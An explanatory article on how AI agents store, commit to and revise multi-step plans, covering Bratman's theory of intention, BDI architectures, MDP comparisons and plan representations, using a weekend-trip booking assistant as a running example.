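# How AI agents should represent, commit to and revise multi-step plans

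## What a stored plan is and what it does for an agent

An agent, whether a person, a robot or a computer program, can choose each step as it comes or settle several steps in advance. A plan is a structure of intended steps that the agent has adopted, keeps from one action to the next, and can still change. Research on how such plans should work goes back largely to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who developed a planning theory of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). In that theory, an intention is a commitment to do something or bring something about, and plans consist of intentions. Plans are usually incomplete, and they guide the agent's later reasoning. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for artificial agents, and a good deal of later work on software agents starts from that design.

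A user wants a weekend in New York, so an assistant agent, a program with access to a calendar and a payment card, books a train, a hotel and a ticket for a Broadway musical on Saturday night. A week later, one of the user's favourite singers announces a concert in Washington for the same evening. This example adapts one in Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, where the traveller makes the bookings rather than a program. Though ordinary, it illustrates most of the difficulties about plans.

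### Plans, recipes, goals, desires and predictions

The word "plan" can mean what the assistant is going to do or a method on file that nobody is following. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, kept the word for a state of mind, in the same category as beliefs and desires. He regarded the method on file as an abstract structure, perhaps a partial function from circumstances to actions, which one could use to describe the planning of many different people. Bratman and colleagues apply this distinction to machines, using "plan" for what the agent has adopted, "recipe" for a method it merely knows about, and "plan library" for a store of recipes. They suggest treating the library as part of the agent's beliefs, since a recipe amounts to a belief that certain actions would produce certain effects under certain conditions. The assistant may have recipes for reaching Boston by coach and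 for getting money back from a hotel without being committed to doing either.

A goal specifies an end state but not how to reach it. Storing the goal still helps an agent recover from failures. In the panel discussion *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* (Georgeff, Pell and colleagues), Michael Georgeff argues that conventional software runs each subroutine without a record of its purpose, so it cannot recover from a failure unless a programmer foresaw it. People recover from a missed train because they know where they are and remember where they wanted to go. But many itineraries satisfy the goal "the user is in New York by Friday night", and an agent that stores only this goal has not chosen among them.

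Desires are even less constrained, because they need not be consistent with each other. In Bratman's example, someone wants to play basketball today and also to finish a paper today, knowing there isn't time for both. It is rational to want both but not to intend both. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) similarly allows an air-traffic system to have the objectives of landing one aircraft at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and maximizing runway use, even when no schedule achieves all three. The New York assistant can likewise record that its user would love to see the musical and hear the singer, but it can commit to only one of them for Saturday night.

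Intending is also different from predicting, although philosophers disagree about this. Some hold that anyone who intends to do something must believe they will do it, since it sounds odd to say "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go." Bratman replies with the example of an absent-minded cyclist who plans to stop at a bookstore on the way home but tends to ride on "automatic pilot" and, on reflection, would not bet on stopping. He requires only that a rational agent not hold beliefs that are inconsistent with its doing what it intends. This weaker condition suits software well. The assistant may know that the theatre's payment page fails half the time and keep the purchase in its plan without a settled belief that it will go through. It may also be quite sure that the train will run late without intending that.

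### Why intentions get a place of their own

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model describes an agent in terms of its beliefs, desires and intentions. Of the three, intention is the disputed one. An older account in philosophy explains action by desire and belief alone, in which the agent wants something, believes that an action will bring it about, and acts.

Ties give one reason to doubt that this is enough. Donald Davidson, a philosopher who had earlier tried to do without intentions as separate states, came to identify an intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets out Bratman's objection, which applies when, for example, an assistant has to choose between two equally good hotels. If intending to book one means judging it better than the other, the assistant can never book either. If it means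 judging it no worse than the other, the assistant may intend to book both for the same night, although it knows that the user will sleep in only one. Ranking the options doesn't select one, so the agent also needs some record of which it picked.

Rao and Georgeff reach a similar conclusion from an engineering problem. In their air-traffic system, the wind changes both while the system computes a landing sequence and while the aircraft fly it. Under classical decision theory, the system would choose again after every change, but this takes time, and the world may change again during the calculation. A conventional program would run its chosen sequence to the end regardless and might miss its objective. Any approach between these extremes requires the system to store its latest choice so that it can continue with it or occasionally revise it. Rao and Georgeff call the component that stores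 this choice the system's intentions. The choice is the output of the most recent run of the selection procedure. Their argument assumes that the system can tell at once when a potentially significant change has occurred. This is a large assumption, because recognizing that a change matters often takes most of the effort.

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs rather than a further kind of mental state. As Cariani points out, this disagreement matters little to someone building an agent, because mere desires and intentions do different jobs in the architecture either way. A programmer who agrees with Sinhababu still has to mark which desires the agent is currently acting on.

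A system labelled "BDI" may have little to do with Bratman. In the same panel discussion as Georgeff, Pollack distinguished models that merely use the concepts of belief, desire and intention from models that also adopt what she called Bratman's Claim, that rational agents concentrate their reasoning on what they already intend and tend to pass over options that conflict with it. Georgeff and colleagues also include her warning that users of the Procedural Reasoning System, a programming environment for building BDI applications, can respect Bratman's Claim or ignore it. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, add that in most BDI implementations a developer writes the plans beforehand and the agent only selects among them. They also complain that newer agents built on language models increasingly drop BDI concepts. So a data structure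 named "intentions" or "plan" is weak evidence that a system has plans in Bratman's sense. The better test is whether what the system stores affects what it later reasons about.

### What a plan does for later reasoning

Bratman and colleagues explain that effect with an agent who has planned to attend a meeting at a certain hour. She no longer has to keep weighing her whole situation. Her plan gives her a definite problem to solve, how to get there on time, and lets her ignore any option that would keep her away. When she arranges the rest of her day, she can normally assume that she will be at the meeting.

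The New York plan works the same way. Once the assistant has committed to the Saturday musical, it has to work out how to do what it already intends, which is called means-end reasoning. Here, that means finding the user a way into the city and somewhere to sleep. It can rule out invitations to lunch in Chicago that Saturday without further thought. When it compares hotels, it can assume the user will leave the theatre late on Saturday night, and so prefer one within walking distance. Without that assumption, it would have no sensible way to compare the hotels' locations. The 1988 design deals mainly with how plans set problems and rule out options, and less with how they supply assumptions.

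These services would be of little use to an agent that could compute everything instantly, because it could work out the best available course of action at every moment. A resource-bounded agent, one whose reasoning takes time or computation that it could use for something else, cannot do this. Bratman and colleagues add that the longer an agent deliberates (weighs options against one another and chooses one), the more likely the world is to change in ways that undercut the assumptions of its deliberation. For example, the good hotels may sell out while an assistant compares forty of them. Bratman and colleagues fault both of the traditions they inherited on this point. Decision theorists took the list of alternatives as given and asked only how to choose from it, and most designers of planning programs assumed that the world would not change while the program planned.

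An agent has limited knowledge as well as limited time. It cannot foresee everything that will happen before Saturday, so a minute-by-minute schedule drawn up three weeks ahead would mostly be wasted effort. Bratman therefore expects plans to be partial, leaving some times, orderings or means undecided. An agent should also keep every plan open to revision, because it will later know more than it did when it adopted the plan.

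### Consistency, means-end coherence and stability

According to Bratman, a plan can play this role only if it meets three demands, each of which holds other things being equal. He defends the demands by their long-run usefulness, though this defence has critics.

Consistency requires that the agent could carry out all of its plans together if its beliefs are true. Bratman calls a set of intentions weakly consistent if they fit into one plan that does not contradict itself, and strongly consistent if that plan also agrees with what the agent believes. He requires strong consistency. Intentions to arrive at Penn Station at 19:40 and to be in a theatre seat at 20:00 are weakly consistent, but they are not strongly consistent if the assistant believes that the journey from the station to the theatre takes half an hour.

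Means-end coherence requires the agent to fill in a plan with sufficient means by the time they are needed. An intention to be in New York on Friday night with no transport arranged is an acceptable partial plan three weeks ahead, but is defective by Friday afternoon. In the 1988 design, the agent may work on the missing means at any time before they are needed, and must do so once the plan is in danger of becoming incoherent.

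Stability requires plans to resist reconsideration and abandonment to a reasonable degree. If the assistant reconsidered New York every time it read a new event listing, its plan would save it no deliberation. Bratman and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is in tension with the agent's need to respond to what it did not foresee, and they assign one component of their architecture to balance the two.

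### The architecture

That architecture later became known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). It has four stores of information: beliefs, desires, the plan library, and the agent's intentions, structured into plans. It also has four processes: a means-end reasoner, an opportunity analyser, a filter and a deliberation process.

Suppose the assistant's only intention so far is that its user see the musical on Saturday night. The means-end reasoner generates ways to fill in this partial plan, such as a train on Friday afternoon, a coach on Friday evening or a flight on Saturday morning. The opportunity analyser generates options in response to perceived changes in the surroundings, such as a sudden discount at a better hotel or the Washington concert. These options need not serve anything the agent already intends.

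Options from both sources go to the filter, where a compatibility check compares them with the agent's existing plans. If the user has a work call on Friday afternoon, the train fails the check, while the coach and the flight pass. The agent then deliberates over the remaining options and adds the one it chooses to its plan as a new intention. If it picks the coach, it must still choose a departure and a fare, but the choice also rules out further options, so the agent has less to consider in the next round. The concert fails the compatibility check, and the assistant would normally drop it. However, the filter's second part, the filter override, is a quick test that can still send an incompatible option to deliberation.

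Plans also fail. If the coach company cancels the service, the assistant has to give up that part of its plan. It still intends the end that the coach was a means to, so the larger plan risks becoming incoherent, and the means-end reasoner has to plan the journey again. If the musical closes, there may be no larger plan to repair, but the desire that led to the booking may survive, and a suitable opportunity can prompt new deliberation later.

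Filtering saves effort only if it takes much less work than deliberating. Bratman and colleagues suggest restricting the compatibility check to clashes that a program can detect quickly, such as overlapping times. Alternatively, the designer can accept a "leaky" filter, which lets some incompatible options through, or a "clogged" one, which blocks some compatible ones. Cariani, citing later work by Pollack and Ringuette, notes that a separate filter may be redundant for easy problems, where deliberation already takes very little work.

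The design specifies what each part is for and how the parts connect, but not how any of them computes its results. Its closing list of missing procedures includes detecting threats to means-end coherence, proposing options when the environment changes, monitoring plans as beliefs change, checking compatibility and overriding the filter. It does not prescribe a method of deliberation either, so Cariani has to assume some kind of expected-value calculation to develop his own proposal. This openness has made IRMA easy to borrow from but hard to refute, because when an agent on this pattern performs badly, the fault may lie with one designer's filter or override rather than with the general idea.

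### Reopening a plan and changing it

When the singer announces the Washington concert, the assistant faces two problems that are easy to confuse. It first has to decide whether the news justifies reconsidering its settled weekend plan, which Cariani calls the reconsideration question. If it does reconsider and chooses the concert, it then has to work out what else must change, which is the revision question. That means cancelling the New York hotel, exchanging the train ticket, reselling the ticket to the musical and finding somewhere to stay in Washington.

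Reconsideration reopens deliberation about something the agent already intends, and it may well leave the plan unchanged. For example, the assistant might use some computation to compare the two evenings and then stay with the musical. Revision changes the plan and then restores its consistency and coherence. New options can prompt reconsideration, but in Cariani's account so can new information, such as the theatre postponing the show, or a change in desires, such as the user going off musicals.

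An agent can be good at deciding when to reconsider a plan but bad at revising it, or the reverse. An assistant that reopens its plans at the right moments may still forget to cancel the hotel. Another may update every booking correctly, but do so whenever a new concert is announced. Researchers have also studied the two tasks with different tools. Those who study reconsideration look for ways an agent can tell, with little computation, when deliberation would be worthwhile. Several formal treatments of revision use ideas from the logic of belief revision, which describes how a reasoner should adjust its beliefs when it accepts a new one.

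## When an agent should store a plan at all

An agent can complete a multi-step task without storing a plan. It can keep nothing from earlier steps and decide what to do at each one. Or, before it starts, it can compute a policy, which gives an action for every state the world might be in. If the weekend assistant decided afresh at every step, it would think through the whole trip again before each booking. With a policy, it would start with a response to a cancelled train, a full hotel, both together and every other combination. If it stored a plan instead, it would pick one course of action, mostly keep to it and deal with surprises if they came.

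Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons for planning ahead instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. Agents have limited time to deliberate, and settled intentions help them coordinate with other people and with their own activities at other times.

### What each design costs

Storing a plan can save an agent deliberation time. Suppose a task has ten steps that take one unit of time each, and working out a plan takes four units. An agent that replans before every step spends 10 × (4 + 1) = 50 units, while one that plans once spends 4 + 10 = 14. In general, storing the plan saves (n − 1) × c units, where n is the number of steps and c is the time it takes to make a plan. This overstates the saving somewhat, since planning the last two steps should take less work than planning all ten.

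The agent that plans once risks following a plan that no longer works. If each step has an independent 5% chance of invalidating the plan, the plan survives all ten steps with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An agent that never checks its plan will therefore be following a broken one by the end of about 40% of tasks. If the agent could detect breakdowns without using any units, and replanned only when one occurred, it would replan an average of 0.5 times per task. It would then use about 16 units on average, provided the new plans were no longer than the old. Detection always uses something, but it could use about 34 units per task before the total reached 50.

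An agent that chooses each action afresh needs up-to-date information about the world at every step and a planner fast enough to use it. It has no outdated plan to follow, but it may act too late.

A policy moves the work of choosing actions to before the task starts. If twenty yes-or-no facts matter to the task, they combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, and the policy needs an action for each. A modern computer can easily store a table of that size, but every further fact doubles it, and forty facts give more than a trillion entries. To fill in the table, the designer also has to know the likely results of each action in each state and how good they would be. For the assistant, that includes the chance of reselling a theatre ticket when the train has stopped running and the hotel won't give a refund.

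The standard mathematical form of this problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, a reward function R and a discount factor β. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for that action, and β, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and in the basic version the agent always knows which state it is in. An optimal policy picks the action with the highest expected discounted reward in every state. Value iteration can find such a policy by repeatedly updating the estimated value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

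*On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) compares a policy with the simple sequence of actions that a BDI agent plans and follows. The sequence takes much less computation than a policy, but the agent has to compute it during the task, and it becomes less useful whenever events push the agent off its path. In the paper's example, an agent plans to go from state 18 through states 23 and 25 to state 79. An action misfires and the agent lands in state 28, where the next action in its plan would take it back to state 18. A policy already specifies what to do in state 28, whereas the planning agent has to recognize where it is and replan.

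However, a policy covers only the states in its model. If the model doesn't include whether there is a concert in Washington, the announcement of one doesn't change the assistant's description of the world, so the policy gives the same action. In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) called it an open question whether compiling all of an agent's decisions in advance is feasible in complex domains. Neural networks have since weakened the objection that the table would be too large, because a trained network can map states to actions without a separate entry for each state. But a network may still choose badly in states unlike those it was trained on.

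### When a plan would be pointless

The saving of (n − 1) × c shrinks toward zero as planning takes less computation. Cariani, drawing on Pollack and Ringuette, notes that easy problems may not need a separate filter. By the same reasoning, they may not need the stored plan that the filter relies on. A navigation app that can recompute the best route in a few milliseconds saves almost no time by keeping the old one, which may lead into a traffic jam.

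Cariani doubts that deliberation takes so little computation in most of the cases that matter. His examples are an agent deciding what to talk about and when to change the subject, and an agent finishing a half-written script. Neither agent has a list of options short enough for a program to score every one.

Coordination can also justify a plan, even when deliberation takes no time or computation. If a friend is going to meet the user outside the theatre, she needs to know on Wednesday where the user will be on Saturday. She could in principle predict what an agent with unlimited computing power will choose, but not if two evenings are equally good and the agent picks between them at random each time it deliberates. Bratman similarly points out that I will be more willing to make lunch appointments with you if I know that you rarely reconsider them. So a separate plan is pointless only if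 deliberation takes almost no time or computation and nobody, including the agent itself, needs to rely on the choice in advance.

### Plans against policies in the Tileworld

Early experiments on BDI agents compared them only with one another, so they didn't show how far the agents fell short of the best possible performance. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons tried to measure this gap by running MDP agents on the same problem. They used a simplified version of Pollack and Ringuette's Tileworld, a grid on which holes appear and disappear at random. An agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes, rather than by pushing a tile into it as in the original. It can move in eight directions and knows where every hole is. The BDI agent plans a route to one hole at a time.

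Even in this small world, an exact policy soon becomes impractical to compute as the grid grows. On an n × n grid, the agent can be on any of n² squares, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so there are n² × 2^(n²) states. A 3 × 3 grid has 4,608. A 4 × 4 grid has 1,048,576, the same number as the twenty facts above, because it takes four yes-or-no facts to specify the agent's position and sixteen to specify which squares have holes. A 5 × 5 grid has about 839 million, and a 7 × 7 grid has more than 10¹⁶. Simari and Parsons put the limit of direct calculation at 4 × 4 or 5 × 5.

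They therefore had to approximate for larger grids. Some of their MDP agents considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. Another used a "moving window", in which four overlapping 4 × 4 solutions covered the 7 × 7 area around the agent. They ran each agent twenty times at each rate of change and measured the share of holes it reached.

On the 7 × 7 grid, the best approximation, which tracked three holes, beat the BDI agent. It won even when the BDI agent could replan without losing any time, so planning time cannot explain the gap. A more likely reason is that the BDI agent plans for one hole at a time and ignores what lies beyond it. If two holes are equally close but one is next to a cluster of others, value iteration will choose that one.

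On a 20 × 20 grid, the order reversed. The BDI agent, which now spent two time steps each time it planned, did far better than the MDP approximations when the world changed slowly and never did worse. When the world changed very fast, the results converged, partly because holes vanished before any agent could reach them. Simari and Parsons's later book, *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, draws the same contrast between small worlds and those too large to solve exactly.

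The second result favors plans less than it appears to, because the BDI agent could see all 400 squares while the moving-window agent could see only three squares in each direction. Simari and Parsons call their approximations crude and their work preliminary, and a better approximation might well have closed the gap. The experiment does support the claim that a method needing little computation can look at the whole problem when a more demanding one can't. It provides little evidence about rigid commitment, since the BDI agent they borrowed adapted how often it reconsidered.

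The two designs are also more closely related than this comparison suggests. Simari and Parsons give a procedure for reading a plan off a policy: start from the current state, follow the policy's actions assuming each has its most likely outcome, and stop at a state better than its neighbours. A set of plans can also be turned into a policy by having the agent do nothing in any state that no plan passes through, though they admit that this policy is not very good. They also argue that an agent that chose both its goals and its plans optimally would take the same actions as an optimal policy, ties aside. But a BDI agent normally chooses its goal before working out the means, and they blame this order for its difficulty in behaving optimally. To choose optimally, the assistant would have to know that New York was a better destination than Boston before it had looked at any fares.

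### Whether intentions are anything extra

Like Sinhababu, some other philosophers reduce intentions to beliefs and desires. According to Cariani, J. David Velleman and Michael Ridge can grant that an intention is not the same as any single desire and still hold that a complex of beliefs and desires constitutes it. Reductionists don't all agree on which attitudes make up an intention. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, counts Velleman and Kieran Setiya among the philosophers who identify intentions with beliefs. Clark thinks that intending always comes with a belief, but that the belief is not part of the intention.

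Boella's *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents* (2002) turns the reductionist idea into a design. The planner starts with rough plans and gives each a range of possible value. With invented numbers, going by rail might be worth between 40 and 70, depending on the train, and flying between 10 and 35. The planner can then discard flying without looking at any flights. It then replaces "by rail" with more specific plans, whose ranges are narrower. Meanwhile, the options lose value as time passes. A separate component estimates when further refinement will lose more value than it gains and stops the search, and the best plan at that point becomes the intention.

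Bratman objected to treating an intention as a very strong desire because a desire, however strong, leaves open what the agent will do. Boella answers that the decision stays settled because looking for alternatives would take too much effort, so the design doesn't need commitment as a basic component. But his agent still stores the plan it produced and uses it later, so he has explained the stored plan rather than eliminated it. This fits Cariani's view that a designer may distinguish intentions by their function, whatever they reduce to.

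Other replies draw on evidence about people. Cariani points to the philosopher Richard Holton, who criticizes reductionism and discusses psychological evidence that people have states with the broad features of intentions. Carruthers, in *The Will*, a short account of part of his book *Explaining our Actions* (2025), says that cognitive science relies on an irreducible notion of intention, often under the name "prospective memory". He also describes how such states sustain themselves. When a student remembers that she meant to study for a test, the intention directs her attention to the textbook and suppresses competing stimuli, such as the video game beside it. Noticing that an option would block an existing goal also produces a slight negative feeling, which discourages her from considering it further. This closely resembles the compatibility check in the 1988 architecture. But the evidence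 is about human brains, and cognitive science's use of an unreduced notion of intention doesn't prove that the notion can't be reduced.

### Whether a future intention makes demands of its own

Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, accepts that people have intentions about the future but denies that these intentions create any rational requirements of their own. In his view, the requirements come from what the agent is doing now or from its judgements about what would be good.

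Tenenbaum looks for a case where only an intention could rationally require someone to act. A woman judges that a December holiday would be good and finds several destinations equally attractive. She settles on Paris, and a few days later buys a nonrefundable ticket. Before she settles, any requirement on her comes from her judgement that a holiday would be good. Once she has the ticket, the money at stake is enough to explain why she should go to Paris. Only in the days between could the intention alone require her to stick with Paris. He thinks it would not be irrational for her to switch to London during those days for no reason, because London would be just as good.

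A harder case is Larry, who is choosing between a career as a footballer and life as a stay-at-home father. Neither option is better, but they aren't equal either, so a difference of $200 doesn't make one better than the other. He chooses football, spends $200 on a ball and net, and changes his mind the next day. Tenenbaum suggests that this looks foolish because we imagine Larry continuing to spend money and change his mind until he is broke. That would be irrational, but a rule against doing this too often doesn't forbid doing it once, just as someone who shouldn't accept every drink at a party needn't refuse them all.

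Tenenbaum argues that if an agent may drop an intention freely, the intention alone can't require the agent to take the means to it. The only remaining requirement is a disposition not to reconsider without special circumstances, and its best support comes from the limits of particular agents rather than from the nature of intention. He quotes Holton's argument that limited agents need some way to store a decision so that they can act on it tomorrow without deliberating again. Tenenbaum doubts that such considerations yield strict requirements, but he leaves the full argument for elsewhere.

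Carruthers's evidence doesn't refute Tenenbaum, who agrees that intentions tend to persist and are useful because they do. That concession matters more to someone designing an agent than what he denies, because the limits he sets aside as "external" are the main reason to store a plan. A designer is also choosing a disposition that will operate thousands of times, and Tenenbaum agrees that a pattern of switching can be ruinous. This doesn't mean the agent should resist every switch. It could change its mind freely until the losses from switching began to mount, but it would have to keep track of them.

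### Stability as a side effect of scheduling

In *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions*, a comment on Bratman's paper of the same year, Smith (1992) accepts that intentions rationally resist reconsideration but explains this more simply. An agent whose reasoning takes time has to schedule its cognitive tasks, and stability is a by-product of the schedule. Suppose the assistant has three jobs waiting: finding a hotel, answering a question from its user and looking into the Washington concert. Until it looks into the concert, it keeps acting on the New York plan, even though nobody has programmed it to favor that plan. Smith holds that this effect occurs in every actual system, because no actual system reasons instantly and without using resources.

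Bratman had already considered a view on which a prior intention is stable only because reconsidering it takes time and effort. He thought this view left out that people usually decide whether to reconsider by habit rather than by deliberation, and that those habits also affect how well they can coordinate. Coordination seems to merit separate treatment in a machine too. When the assistant's queue is empty, scheduling alone gives it no reason not to reconsider the New York plan. A designer who wants it to keep the plan without reconsidering must give reconsideration a low priority or a penalty even when there is time to spare, which amounts to a rule in favour of existing plans. Scheduling can explain why every real agent has some stability, but it doesn't show that the agent has the right amount.

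The two also disagree about whether people and machines need different standards. Bratman holds that a reflective person who can clearly see that changing course would be worth the trouble should reconsider, whatever her habits, unless she has reason to distrust her judgement. He conjectures that a designer can install whichever general strategy works best in the long run, even if it makes no exception for such clear cases. Smith replies that reflection can't override all the rules of practical reasoning, so people's supposed capacity to evaluate their own reasoning doesn't justify different standards. If Smith is right, designers can choose whether to give an artificial agent an exception for clear cases, but we can't assume that people have one.

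## What to write into a plan and what to leave open

The simplest format for a stored plan is a list of actions: buy the train ticket, book the hotel, buy the theatre ticket. The weekend assistant could follow this list as long as nothing went wrong. But if the hotel cancelled the booking, the assistant would need information the list doesn't contain: why the user wanted a hotel, by when, and which other steps relied on it.

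### What an entry can record

Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, drew up 18 questions that a formal record of an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions should answer. For a plan, these include which goal it serves, what justifies it, what order its tasks come in and how long it remains valid. Planning programs usually record two more things about each step: its preconditions, which must be true for the step to be possible, and its effects, which the step makes true. A full entry for the hotel might look like this:

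| Field | Entry for the hotel | What the assistant can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Book a room for Friday and Saturday nights | Act at all |
| Preconditions | The card works; a room is free | Tell whether the step is possible yet |
| Effects | The user has a room | Check that the step worked, or see which steps it helps or harms |
| Purpose | Somewhere to sleep near the theatre | Find a substitute, or drop the step once it is pointless |
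| Ordering and time limits | Before check-in; free cancellation until Wednesday | Know how long the step can wait |
| Assumed beliefs | The musical is on Saturday night | Recognize which news affects the step |
| Status | Attempted, awaiting confirmation | Avoid booking twice or not at all |

Preconditions and assumed beliefs are easy to confuse. Suppose a plan assumes the musical is on Saturday, but it moves to Sunday. The assistant can still book a room for Saturday, because every precondition of booking holds, but the room won't be much use.

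A step's status needs more values than "done" and "not done". If the program crashes after sending a payment but before recording the result, it can see from the status "attempted" that it should check with the hotel before paying again. Some designs also store the conditions that would end the commitment, or the user constraint that a step depends on.

Several recent systems fill in some of these fields automatically. *SDA-PLANNER* (2025), a planner for robots, can get the preconditions and effects of each action from a language model, and uses them to diagnose errors, order actions and replan. In *HyperAgent* (2026), a language model writes a graph of subtasks for an agent that uses software tools. Each subtask has a goal, expected outputs or effects, and candidate tools. A plan in a text file can hold the same fields, but the format doesn't require the agent to fill them in.

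There is little direct evidence on how much a richer record helps a language model reason. Zuppiroli and colleagues gave GPT-4o nine tests on spotting inconsistencies, with and without their ontology in the prompt. The ontology helped in two, but in one of those the extra "contradiction" was that someone was buying water filters while at work, which is possible with a phone.

### Fixed sequences

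A planner can find a fixed sequence of actions by searching forward. It starts from the current state, tries each action whose preconditions hold, works out the resulting state, and repeats until the goal is true. It can also search backward from the goal, by picking an action that achieves part of the goal, replacing that part with the action's preconditions, and repeating until every remaining condition is already true. Backward search often has fewer actions to consider, because an assistant could do thousands of things right now, but only a few would get someone to New York.

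Sequences are easy to check and follow. The agent simulates the steps one by one to see whether each is possible, and during execution it only has to remember its place. But a sequence doesn't show which parts of the order matter. The assistant could make its three bookings in any of six orders, but the list gives only one. If the hotel's website is down, an agent that follows the list strictly will wait for it when it could be buying the theatre ticket.

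The missing information can be recovered afterwards, with some work. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) compares repeated successful runs by language-model agents and infers which steps had to come first and which merely happened to. An agent planning something new has no such runs to compare. *LOGIV* (2026), a system for robots, needs only one sequence, provided that every action comes with its preconditions and effects. For each precondition, it finds the nearest earlier step that supplies the condition, with nothing in between that undoes it, and links the two steps. *LOGIV* cautions that other orders consistent with its graph may not work. A link shows which earlier step supplies a condition, but in a different order another step could undo that condition before it is used.

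### Causal links and threats

A partially ordered plan deals with this problem. It consists of a set of actions A, a set of ordering constraints O and a set of causal links L. A causal link records that one action, the producer, supplies a condition that another, the consumer, needs. The plan also contains two dummy actions. "Start" has no preconditions, and its effects are the facts that are true at the beginning. "End" has no effects, and its preconditions are the goals.

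To make the New York trip slightly harder, let the user also ask the assistant to cancel a theatre-club membership. The membership gives access to a members' sale, where the assistant means to buy the ticket for the musical. These are the main links:

| Producer | Condition | Consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The membership is active | Buy the theatre ticket |
| Buy the theatre ticket | The user has a theatre ticket | See the musical |
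| Buy the train ticket | The user has a train ticket | Take the train |
| Take the train | The user is in New York | See the musical |
| Take the train | The user is in New York | Check in |
| Book the hotel | The user has a reservation | Check in |
| Check in | The user has a room | End |
| See the musical | The user has seen the musical | End |
| Cancel the membership | The membership is cancelled | End |

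The planner builds this plan backward from End. It keeps an agenda of conditions that still need an action to supply them, at first only the goals. It takes one condition, such as "the user has seen the musical", and chooses an action that makes it true, either a new one or one already in the plan. It adds a causal link from that action to the one that needs the condition, places the first before the second, and puts any new action's preconditions on the agenda. It stops when the agenda is empty and no action threatens a link.

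An action threatens a link if it would make the link's condition false and the ordering constraints allow it to fall between the producer and the consumer. The planner checks each new link against every action and each new action against every link. Here, cancelling the membership threatens the first link in the table because it makes "the membership is active" false, and nothing so far stops the assistant from cancelling before it buys the theatre ticket.

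The planner can remove a threat by moving the threatening action before the producer (demotion) or after the consumer (promotion). Demotion is impossible here because nothing can come before Start. The planner therefore promotes the cancellation by adding one constraint, that buying the theatre ticket comes before cancelling the membership.

Reordering doesn't always work. If the membership renews on Wednesday and the members' sale opens on Thursday, the assistant can't cancel before the renewal and still buy in the sale. The planner then has to go back and find another way to get the ticket, perhaps through the general sale.

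Before the planner added the constraint, the seven real actions could come in 210 orders. The constraint leaves 129 of these, whereas a fixed sequence would have recorded only one. Leaving the order open also gives the planner less to search through, because it can choose how to supply one condition without also deciding where the action falls in the whole sequence.

These guarantees depend on strong assumptions in the basic version of the algorithm: every action has a certain outcome, the planner knows the starting state completely, and only the agent's actions change anything. The first assumption fails here because a train can be cancelled, and the last fails because a theatre can sell out while the agent is still planning. The links are still useful, because if the train doesn't run, the assistant can follow them from "take the train" to the two steps that needed the user in New York.

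### Hierarchies of tasks

Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning starts with a task to carry out instead of a state to reach. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) distinguishes primitive tasks, which are ordinary actions, from abstract tasks such as "get to New York", which an agent can't execute directly. Each abstract task has methods, which Bratman and colleagues would call recipes, and each method replaces the task with a network of smaller tasks and ordering constraints.

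*An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) describes the basic procedure. The planner picks a task from the network. If the task is primitive and possible in the current state, the planner applies it and updates the state. If it is abstract, the planner chooses a method, substitutes the method's network for the task, and checks whether the result violates any constraints. When it gets stuck, it can go back and choose another method. For the New York trip, it might produce this hierarchy:

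- Spend the weekend in New York
  - Get there (by train)
    - Buy the train ticket
    - Take the train
  - Stay overnight (at a hotel)
    - Book the hotel
    - Check in
  - See the musical (through the members' sale)
    - Buy the theatre ticket
    - Attend
- Cancel the theatre-club membership

The plan has the same seven actions as before, now grouped by purpose. If the assistant gives up on the train, it can drop both train steps together, keep "get there" and look for another method. But the hierarchy alone doesn't show that the cancellation could ruin the ticket purchase, because the two steps are in different branches.

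A totally ordered HTN planner finishes one branch before starting the next. With this hierarchy, the user would arrive in New York before the assistant booked a hotel. The designer could avoid this by regrouping the steps under "make the bookings" and "travel", but would then lose the grouping by purpose. Other HTN planners let steps from different branches interleave, which makes the planning problem harder. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance. The totally ordered version is decidable if every task names specific objects, though solving it can still take exponential time. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) addresses the related problem of loosening the order of a hierarchical plan while respecting the orderings that its methods require.

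The methods also limit which plans the planner can find. An HTN solution must be executable and reachable by applying methods to the original task. If the user's cousin has a spare bed in Brooklyn but no method for "stay overnight" involves relatives, the planner will never suggest staying there. The causal-link planner would find that option if its list of actions included sleeping at the cousin's. But methods also let a designer build in sensible ways of doing things and keep out silly ones.

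Researchers on BDI programming often use a related structure, the goal-plan tree. It lists alternative ways of achieving each goal, along with the actions and subgoals each alternative requires. The agent needs only one alternative for each goal, but has to complete everything under the one it chooses. Most of a goal-plan tree is therefore not a plan in Bratman's sense. The assistant's tree includes the train, the coach and the flight, but the assistant hasn't adopted the coach or the flight. Unless the tree also marks which alternatives the assistant has chosen, it is part of the assistant's plan library.

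### Pollack's account of having a plan

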